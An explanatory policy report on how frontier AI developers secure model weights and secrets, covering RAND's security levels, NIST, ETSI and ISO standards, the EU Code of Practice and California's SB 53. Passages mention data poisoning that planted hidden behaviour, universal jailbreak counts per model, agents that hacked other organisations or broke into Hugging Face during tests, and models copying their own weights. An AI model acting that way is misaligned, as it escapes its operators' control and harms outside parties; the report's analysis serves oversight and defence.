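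*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a two- to three-year programme led by the White House. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services, such as quarterly attack exercises by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. The government would first study whether a highly secure AI data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The government would own these and operate them with companies, much as it does the national laboratories.

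This could give developers protection they cannot buy. It would also place their most valuable secrets in government buildings, perhaps in the same building as their rivals' models. Companies would want rules on what officials may inspect and whether an agency that finds a weakness during an exercise may use what it saw for any other purpose. Nevo's proposal does not include such rules.

### What the standard gives away

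Like most published requirements, the draft contains almost no details about any particular firm, such as the size of its data cap or the location of its enclaves. It does describe general weaknesses, for example that memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor and that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned training data. This information may help attackers a little, but developers need it to plan their defences.

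Proof of compliance could reveal far more:

- **Model size.** In the earlier example, an assessor who knew that the cap was 40 kilobytes a second and that a theft would take 19 months could multiply the two and get two terabytes, which shows roughly how many weights the model has.
- **Architecture.** Control SI-7(15) requires chips to run only signed code. It also requires the firm to stop a thief from combining harmless operations into a way of leaking data. One suggested method is for the chip to check that operations run in an approved order. That order could show an assessor how the model works.
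- **Research workflow.** To stay under the cap, a firm might have its strongest model write high-level experiment plans and send them to weaker models outside the enclave. If the firm had to justify its cap, it might have to explain this division of work.
- **Training data.** The firm screens all outside data for attacks and records which version of its detector checked which data. The record could amount to a catalogue of what the firm trains on.
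- **Suppliers.** Control SR-13 requires a list of direct suppliers that connects each product to the project using it.

Even without an audit, chip makers could learn some of a developer's plans, because the developer has to tell them years in advance which security features it wants. These chip makers often supply the developer's rivals too.

A firm could limit much of this disclosure by demonstrating results. An assessor could check, without reading the signed code, that a chip rejects unsigned code. For the cap, the firm might report only that a theft would take more than a year, if someone trustworthy had checked the calculation. The approved order of operations is harder to withhold, because the assessor has to judge whether the order itself is safe.

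The draft does not currently require firms to show any of this to a government or independent auditor. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the protected rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-attestation gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Objections to the levels

Critics worry most about harm to research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, shares some of these concerns, and said in a talk that US security clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that the strict division of information in government programmes is prohibitively costly. Many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre.

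Supporters reply that a country can develop these protections without using them immediately. Nevo argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI development. To limit disruption, the SL5 draft also confines its strictest rules to the enclaves and allows remote offices that meet the same physical requirements. These are reasonable answers for SL5, which nobody is proposing as an immediate minimum for every developer. But the option still costs money, and employees who have never worked under such rules may not adapt within six months.

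A second objection is that the levels are hard to measure. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, but does not say whether this means one attempt or a year of them. If a firm's defences stop 95% of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator would have to specify the period and the number of attacks, and even then could not observe the probability directly.

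The lists of controls are easier to check, but experts disagree about how well they work. At the top levels, opinions ranged from thinking SL3's controls would stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even experts who agreed on which measures to include often disagreed about which mattered most. RAND offers the lists as a way to spot firms that fall well short of what experts expect. That is a sensible use, and the lists are probably good enough to set a minimum standard at SL3, where the disagreements were small. They are a weaker basis for certifying that a firm is safe from a foreign intelligence service.

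The 2024 levels also gave little guidance on algorithmic secrets, which RAND deliberately left out. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting these secrets against the same five classes of attacker. They drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors. Six of these were new, including coaxing secrets out of employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff.

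The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At ISL2, teams have an informal rule to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with an access list. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. ISL5 may also require researchers to live on site and accept travel restrictions. A firm can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

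As written, the new levels address the objection, but compliance with them is harder to check without exposing secrets. To confirm that a firm has compartmentalised its secrets, an auditor needs some kind of list of them. Code names, which ISL3 already includes, would help. The auditor could then confirm that few people have access to each compartment without learning what is in it, but could not confirm that the firm had put the right secrets there.

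### How secure are developers now?

Public evidence about which security levels developers have reached consists mostly of informed guesses. In 2024 RAND named eight urgent priorities, such as reducing the number of people with access to model weights and starting insider-threat programmes. It thought most of them feasible within about a year, but found that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them. Since several are part of SL3, this suggests that not all the leading firms had reached that level.

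In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have been starting on SL4, while others were much further behind. This was a personal estimate from someone who worked with the companies, and Thiergart noted that no one states the levels publicly. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. The two estimates suggest some progress, but they may only reflect different judgments.

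Companies' promises are weaker evidence, because a company may do more or less than it has promised. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

There is more agreement about the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that unless developers change course, they will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

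The Cathedral intrusion suggests that one developer can be at different levels for different assets. Under SL3, suppliers should be about as secure as the firm, yet Cathedral's agents got in through third-party software. If they never reached the weights, as Anthropic says, the company could be near SL3 for the weights and well below ISL3 for the research its staff discuss on Slack.

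## What do general cybersecurity standards ask of AI developers?

Most of the security standards that AI developers already use apply to any organisation that holds valuable data, or to any that builds or runs AI systems. Customers and government buyers know these standards, and an established industry of auditors can check compliance with several of them. Unlike RAND's levels SL1 to SL5, they do not specify which attackers a firm should be able to stop, so a developer could comply with all of them and still not know whether its defences would stop a criminal gang.

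### Government baselines

US federal agencies must follow NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of about 1,000 security controls. An agency rates each system by the harm a breach would do and starts from the matching low, moderate or high set of controls. An assessor tests the controls, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Private developers have to follow the catalogue only where a government contract requires it.

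The catalogue covers computer systems in general, so in 2025 NIST began work on overlays that adapt its controls to AI. It renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, because an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, four for organisations that use or adapt AI and one for the firms that develop it.

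The developers' overlay does not exist yet. NIST has planned it as the fourth of five volumes. In a January outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST planned to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and, if it had the resources, to finish the series in 2027. By October 20, its project page listed only that outline and an earlier concept paper.

The outline shows how an overlay would work. NIST can change a control's wording, fill in one of its blanks or add to its explanation. All 11 sample controls get more explanation, one also gets a blank filled in, and none gets new wording. Under the text added to AC-6, on least privilege, an organisation should give users, services, models and data pipelines only the access they need. The sample also includes SC-7(10), on exfiltration. The SL5 draft adds a physical cap on outgoing data to this control,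 but NIST has so far marked it only for more explanation.

These samples are for companies that use AI to predict machine failures or screen job applicants. The outline assumes a moderate rating, which in the federal system means that a breach would do serious, but not severe or catastrophic, harm. That rating seems right for a database of CVs but too low for a model that could help someone build a weapon. NIST intends to revisit the assumption.

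NIST is also writing a less technical guide. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft profile gives each outcome listed in the framework a priority from 1 to 3 and points to SP 800-53 controls that could achieve it. It often adds little else. On physical access to AI systems, its only advice is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", while the SL5 draft calls for interlocking doors and a ban on wireless devices. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so a firm judges its own progress.

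Participants at a January 2026 workshop discussed ideas for more specific, risk-based guidance, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). NIST has since renamed the project but not the draft. The project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for firms that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It was published in October, three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's controls, a threat that the other federal documents barely address. The practices include monitoring agents, keeping evidence, verifying that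 containment works before letting agents resume, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. An honest incident report might reveal what an unreleased model can do, so even voluntary reporting can conflict with commercial secrecy.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is broader. Its 13 principles range from staff training and secure design to the disposal of old models, and they apply to organisations that build AI, run it or control its data. The code is voluntary, but many of its provisions use the word "shall", which marks a requirement that a firm must meet to follow the code.

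The government wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted nearly the same text in December 2025 as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Developers can ignore the standard unless a law or contract refers to it. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK will update its code to match. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether an AI system conforms to the standard. Assessment should be easier than the 13 principles suggest, because ETSI divided an earlier version of the standard into 72 trackable items.

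The ETSI standard also deals with sabotage. Attackers can poison public data before a developer collects it, and the developer is likely to find out only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires developers to document where their public training data came from, and recommends recording the address of each web page and the time of collection. A small number of poisoned documents may be enough to compromise a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

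A record detailed enough to trace 250 documents would also show a rival much about how the developer chose its data. ETSI recommends that developers pass documentation, including the sources of training data, to the companies that run their systems. The provision uses "should", not "shall", so a developer can keep the record without sharing it.

### What customers and the industry ask for

A developer that sells to large companies will usually meet three other standards first, because customers ask for them in contracts. ISO/IEC 27001, from two international standards organisations, sets out how to manage information security. The firm assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, compares those controls with a reference list of 93, and explains any it leaves out. An outside body then audits the firm and issues a certificate.

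ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to managing AI, including who is responsible for a system and how it affects people. A firm could be certified under it while giving its model weights ordinary protection, though the standard's name makes it easy to mistake this for a certificate of AI security.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm judges whether a company's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company designs these controls itself. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add other subjects, such as confidentiality.

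The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* draws on its member companies' publications and on discussions with their security experts. It is closer to a list of specific safeguards, such as phishing-resistant logins and programmes for detecting insider threats. It recommends ISO 27001 and SOC 2 where they apply, and independent audits even where nobody requires them. The Forum calls its recommendations a starting point that may not suit every firm. Membership of an industry body is also a weak basis for enforcement.

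| Standard | Written by | Does it bind developers? | How a firm shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | NIST | Only through government contracts | An assessor tests the controls |
| AI control overlays (COSIS) | NIST | No, and the developers' volume is unwritten | No method yet |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Megas and colleagues for NIST | No | Its own assessment |
| Code of practice and EN 304 223 | UK government; ETSI | Not by themselves | Its own assessment, or an outside one using TS 104 216 |
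| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | ISO and IEC | Only through contracts or laws that cite them | Certificate from an outside body |
| SOC 2 | American Institute of CPAs | Only through contracts | Accountant's report |
| Foundational practices | Frontier Model Forum | No | No set method; the Forum recommends audits |

### One control in three wordings

Three of these texts deal with how to protect stored weights and limit access to them, and their different wordings would lead to very different audits.

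The Forum is the most prescriptive. It recommends encrypting stored weights with a strong standard such as AES-256, and data in transit with version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Security-critical tasks should require at least two privileged administrators. An assessor could check most of this by reading system settings and watching an administrator try, and fail, to perform such a task alone. The firm would not have to reveal the model's size, design or purpose.

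But a firm could follow this advice and still leave the decryption key on the same server as the weights. Encryption in storage also does little to protect a running model, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them.

NIST's draft profile describes the result a firm should achieve and leaves the method to the firm. It calls for firms to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest" and to set access permissions that follow a policy, give people no more access than they need, and divide sensitive duties. A firm could protect stored data by encrypting it with AES-256 or by keeping the disk in a guarded vault. The assessor therefore has to learn which method the firm chose and whether it works. This requires identifying every copy of the weights, including backups, and everyone who can reach each one.

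The ETSI standard is the loosest. Its rule for weights that could be confidential is that "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place". Other provisions narrow the choice of protections a little by requiring separate development environments and least privilege. To judge properly whether protections are proportionate, an assessor would need to know what the model can do, what it cost and who might want it. For an unreleased model, those facts are some of the firm's most closely guarded secrets. A developer could also reveal its plans by saying that its weights are not confidential, since it probably intends to publish them.

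The assessor could instead accept the firm's own view of what is proportionate. The firm would then have to reveal almost nothing, but the assessment would provide almost no evidence that its security measures are in fact proportionate.

A regulator that wants to protect trade secrets therefore has a reason to prefer specific wording, at least for the few controls that experts agree on. It would have to update the text as named algorithms and version numbers become obsolete. It would also have to consider loopholes, such as storing the key on the same server. A second specific rule requiring the key to be on separate hardware would close that loophole without revealing anything more about the model.

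### What a certificate proves

Developers choose which systems an ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report covers, so a customer who is told that a developer has a certificate and a clean report should first ask about their scope. A valid certificate for "operation of the chat service" can leave out the computers on which the firm trains its next model.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) that auditors should obtain a firm's SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports, if available, and confirm that the reports cover its training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. Auditors should also check that the firm has an independent audit at least once a year and has fixed the problems found in earlier audits.

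Certificates and audit reports also cover a limited time. An ISO 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A Type I SOC 2 report describes a firm's controls on a single day, while a Type II report tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. For example, a Type II report for January to June does not cover a data centre that opened in August.

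Even within the scope and the period, auditors usually check only samples. Suppose staff exported model weights 1,000 times and skipped the second approval five times. An auditor who examines 25 exports at random has about an 88% chance of missing all five. A program that checks the whole log would catch them if the log is complete.

How much detail a firm discloses depends on the reader. An ISO certificate describes its scope in a sentence or two, and the detailed findings normally stay with the firm and the certifier. A full SOC 2 Type II report describes the system, lists the auditor's tests and records any failures. The firm typically shows it to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report is a short version for the general public that leaves out the tests. A developer can therefore show customers much of its plan and evidence while disclosing little more than the overall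 result to the public.

In their voluntary guidance for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that a firm publish much of its documentation. They add that it can responsibly leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see them. This arrangement depends on the auditors being competent and independent of the firm that pays them.

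None of these documents shows how skilled an attacker the firm could stop. Anthropic has an ISO 27001 certification, but Cathedral's agents still got into its business systems in October 2026. The certificate may be valid anyway, because it might not cover those systems, and certifying that a firm manages its risks sensibly does not guarantee that nobody will get in. Such certificates are useful evidence of basic competence, but a regulator setting a minimum standard would need to decide for itself which systems they must cover and add controls specific to model weights.

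### Why outsiders can test safeguards but not theft protection

The research organisation FAR.AI has written a standard that avoids these problems, though it covers a different kind of security. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with requests it would normally refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard by the attacks a model should resist. No known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques should reliably get the model to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty.

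The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources. Using only prompts, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones on models from four developers. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
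|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Failing these tests is clear evidence of a weakness, but passing them is weaker evidence of security because they leave out more powerful attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The developers did not have to disclose any code, logs or staff names. Timm and colleagues published the results and gave the unredacted transcripts only to the affected developers.

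This works because a real attacker would type prompts into the same model the testers used. A thief who wants the weights has many other routes, such as bribing an engineer, compromising a supplier or breaking into a building, and an outside tester can try few of these without committing a crime. The tester can do more with the firm's permission, but Cathedral's test shows that the two sides can easily disagree afterwards about what it covered.

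Another difficulty is that testers can make far fewer attempts to steal weights than to jailbreak a model. A jailbreak attempt takes little effort, so testers can make thousands. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations in the pool would work. A serious attempt to steal weights might take a skilled team months. If a firm withstands ten independent attempts, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 26% on the next one's chance of success. Ten attempts of that quality would be an unusually thorough test, and the firm may change its systems before the last one ends.

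Testers would also learn the most from inside the firm, where they could see the designs and look for ways in that outsiders would miss. That is why the attacking team in RAND's SL3 list has access to designs and code. Although outside attacks can reveal poor protection, evidence that a firm is well protected has to come largely from someone who has seen its secrets.

### Voluntary standards or mandatory audits?

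Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards. They want NIST to write a framework for frontier developers that covers both theft and tampering, with three levels corresponding to SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would add the higher levels as the technology they require matures. Companies could choose the level that suits their risks, and government agencies could use the levels as benchmarks when they buy AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne think this would give firms clear guidance, and that government purchasing would encourage adoption without regulation that stifles innovation.

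The same paper proposes attack exercises in which intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' infrastructure and private specialists would try to corrupt models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become mandatory for frontier developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The precedent is a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to show that US defences were inadequate.

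Under this plan, a developer could decline an audit but might have to let government hackers into its training systems, where they could see far more than an auditor working through a checklist. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results and sharing only anonymised lessons, which would keep the results from attackers and rivals but not from the government.

The main argument for mandatory audits is that voluntary standards do least for the firms that most need them. FAR.AI's results illustrate this, since Timm and colleagues say the weak models could have resisted these attacks with publicly described methods that other developers already use. By July 2026, publishing the methods and seeing other developers use them had not been enough to get every developer to adopt them, and a malicious user needs only one weak model. This evidence is about safeguards, but the problem is probably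 worse for protection against theft. Anyone can test a model's safeguards and embarrass its developer, while poor protection of weights may go unnoticed until somebody steals them.

Mandatory audits need specific requirements to check against. An auditor enforcing "proportionate protections" would have wide discretion over what counts as enough and what the firm must disclose. NIST's overlay for developers might be a better basis, but it has not been written, so a law could not sensibly require compliance with it. Requiring ISO 27001 certification would be quick but would probably change little at firms that already have it.

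A government could require outside checks on a few specific safeguards for model weights, such as encryption with separately held keys and two-person approval, and leave broader matters such as staff training and security culture to voluntary standards. The required checks would then cover the controls that are easiest to verify without learning much about the model.

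## What do governments now require, and what may developers withhold?

The European Union requires providers of the most capable AI models to secure them. California and New York require large developers to publish how they protect their models but let the developers choose the level of protection. The US federal government relies on voluntary pledges. The table gives the main terms and omits New York's law because it resembles California's.

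| | Who is covered | Security duty | Who sees the details | What a firm may withhold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Adequate" cybersecurity; signatories of the Code also accept a minimum attacker and a list of controls | The European Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary | From the public, sensitive commercial and security details; from the AI Office, very little | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
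| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow their own practices for securing unreleased weights | The public, after redactions | Trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety | $1 million per violation |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of models above a classified threshold | None made public | National security agencies that review the model | Anything, since participation is voluntary | None |
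| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Auditors and company boards | Anything they have not promised to share | None |

### The EU's legal duty

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

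"Adequate" is about as vague as "proportionate protections" in the ETSI standard. *Recital 115*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the duty and adds that the protection should cover the model's whole lifecycle where appropriate. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties.

The Act does not make clear whether the duty applies before a model is released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that Article 55 does not yet apply to its newest model, which may be the one a thief most wants. However, the recital refers to the model's whole lifecycle, which suggests that the duty does apply before release.

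Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request), a provider can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers security and was written by independent experts whom the AI Office selected. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the full Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so even a signatory could in principle lose a case about whether its security was adequate.

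### What happened to SL3

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and to achieve higher goals such as SL4 or SL5 as the detailed measures specified.

The experts dropped the label SL3 from the final text, which names no level, but they kept SL3's attackers as the minimum. Each signatory writes its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to include insiders and "non-state external threats", and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. It describes non-state external threats as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. RAND's description of the outside attacker at SL3 is almost identical, except that the budget is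 in dollars.

The minimum standard is still weaker than in the draft. A signatory no longer has to match RAND's SL3 controls or an equivalent, but it must report how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's study as an example. The Code's security goal covers states only as "other expected threat actors", so a developer that does not expect an attack from a foreign intelligence service can leave such services out, though it would have to defend that judgment to the AI Office.

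The final commitment also covers fewer assets than the third draft, which protected model weights and "associated assets", including algorithmic insights, training data and training code. The final commitment refers to models and their physical infrastructure, and its detailed measures are mostly about weights. General measures such as strong logins will protect research code, but a signatory can meet the Code without an explicit plan for protecting its algorithmic secrets.

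A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Firms therefore don't have to guard a model that would give a thief no advantage, but the requirement to protect a closed model can end as soon as another company releases the weights of a better one. The commitment does not specify how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at coding, so a developer has some room to choose a comparison that suits it.

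### The Code's list of controls

An appendix to the Code of Practice pairs each security objective with one or more measures. For example, to prevent access to stored weights, a signatory encrypts them with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice to the AI Office.

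This structure limits disclosure by combining prescriptive and outcome-based rules, because only a firm that departs from the list needs to explain its own design in detail. The rule on keys also partly closes the loophole of storing a key on the same server as the weights, since an intruder can't easily copy a key out of the chip. However, an intruder who controls the running server may be able to make the chip use the key.

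For weights that the developer has not published, the other measures include:

- a secure registry of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the firm does not manage
- a review, at least every six months, of which people and software may access them
- interfaces that make copying difficult, for example by limiting the rate of output
- background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access.

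The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats. Signatories must isolate models to reduce the risk that the models copy their own weights to another computer, and must check training data for signs of tampering.

Some familiar safeguards are missing or optional. The list does not require two people to approve accessing or exporting weights. Attack exercises are required only "as appropriate", as is confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it. The Code calls for independent security reviews where a firm's own expertise is inadequate. A developer with a strong security team could conclude it needs no outside reviewer, and the AI Office would then depend largely on the developer's own description of its defences.

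### What the AI Office and the public see

A signatory sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is its Framework, which describes how the firm assesses and reduces risks across all its models. The firm sends the Framework unredacted within five business days of approving it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example with placeholder sections for developers to fill in.

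The second is a Model Report, normally due by the time the developer places a model on the market. The security part must state the Security Goal, describe every security measure in place and explain how they meet the goal. The developer must also include any reports by outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. It can redact its own text only where national security laws require it, so it cannot withhold information from the AI Office merely because it is a trade secret.

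The rest of the report could reveal a good deal to a rival. It contains the system prompt, a high-level description of the architecture and training method, and an outline of the techniques the firm plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. If a new model changes the overall risk landscape, the report may also need to summarise new architectures or scaling laws (how a model's performance relates to its size, data or computing power). The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the architecture. A developer may therefore have to give the regulator some of the algorithmic secrets that the final Code no longer singles out for protection.

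The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require them to mark or explain what they removed, so readers may not know when a summary omits something important.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) finds the same pattern in the Act's general transparency rules, where more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience under a duty of confidentiality. The AI Office receives the security plan and can request supporting records. Nobody publishes a verdict, so a customer can find out that a developer has signed the Code but not whether officials think its security is adequate.

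### How the EU protects what it receives

The AI Office must follow Article 78 of the EU AI Act when handling any information it receives. The article also applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

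Article 78 carries over the exceptions to trade secret protection in the EU's trade secrets directive, which allow some disclosures, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

The greater danger is probably theft from the regulator. The AI Office may hold detailed descriptions of how several leading developers protect their weights, and hints about their next models, so an intelligence service could learn about all of them through one breach. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" but doesn't specify how strong they must be. A developer required to stop professional criminals could reasonably want proof that the AI Office can stop them too.

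The EU could reduce this risk without giving up oversight. The Code of Practice already allows the AI Office to specify a secure channel for Model Reports. Officials could use that channel to read the most sensitive pages on the developer's own systems and keep only their conclusions. They would then find it harder to compare firms, and would need assurance that the developer had not changed the pages between visits.

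### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations began on August 2, 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose the fines shown in the table. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

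The first cases will probably concern how AI agents behave. According to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents hacked other organisations during tests.

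Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If it does, it would presumably also cover the storage of the tested model's weights, so the Act would not require the developer to protect them from theft. The promise to protect unreleased models would then come only from the Code, which a company can decline to sign.

Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the removal of weights by a thief or by the model itself. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports are confidential too, so the public might not learn of a theft from them.

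### California requires a published plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

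A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, so a start-up with little revenue is exempt even if its model is dangerous.

The law covers sabotage, since planting a hidden behaviour would be an unauthorised modification. It does not mention algorithmic secrets. More importantly, it sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak practices and following them.

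Publishing a practice makes it binding, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law. Suppose a framework requires two people to approve every export of model weights, but 40 older servers lack the approval software. If an engineer acting alone exports weights from one of those servers, the developer has broken its own rule and could face a penalty. If the framework had promised only "access controls appropriate to the risk", the same export would probably not violate it.

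Developers therefore have a legal reason to write vaguely, and a careful company that publishes specific promises takes on more risk than a careless one that publishes generalities. The law limits this a little by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If any of these came to include specific controls for protecting model weights, a developer would have to address them publicly.

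### What California allows firms to redact

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the full text for five years. For example, it might state that it removed the names of its monitoring tools because knowing them could help an intruder avoid detection.

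Critics such as Hattingh think developers could overuse the trade-secret ground. Still, because developers must explain their redactions, readers learn more than they do from the EU's summaries. For example, a reader who is told that a company removed two pages on exceptions to its access rules at least knows that exceptions exist and can ask about them.

The state does not automatically receive the redacted text. The attorney general could presumably demand it during an investigation or lawsuit, which is why the duty to keep it matters. But officials would first need a reason to investigate, and that reason might be in the redacted text. In the EU, the regulator normally has the full document from the start.

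California's Office of Emergency Services receives other information in confidence. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

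These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Only staff with a specific need to know may see those about internal use. Officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Few companies train models of this size, so readers may sometimes guess which company an incident involved.

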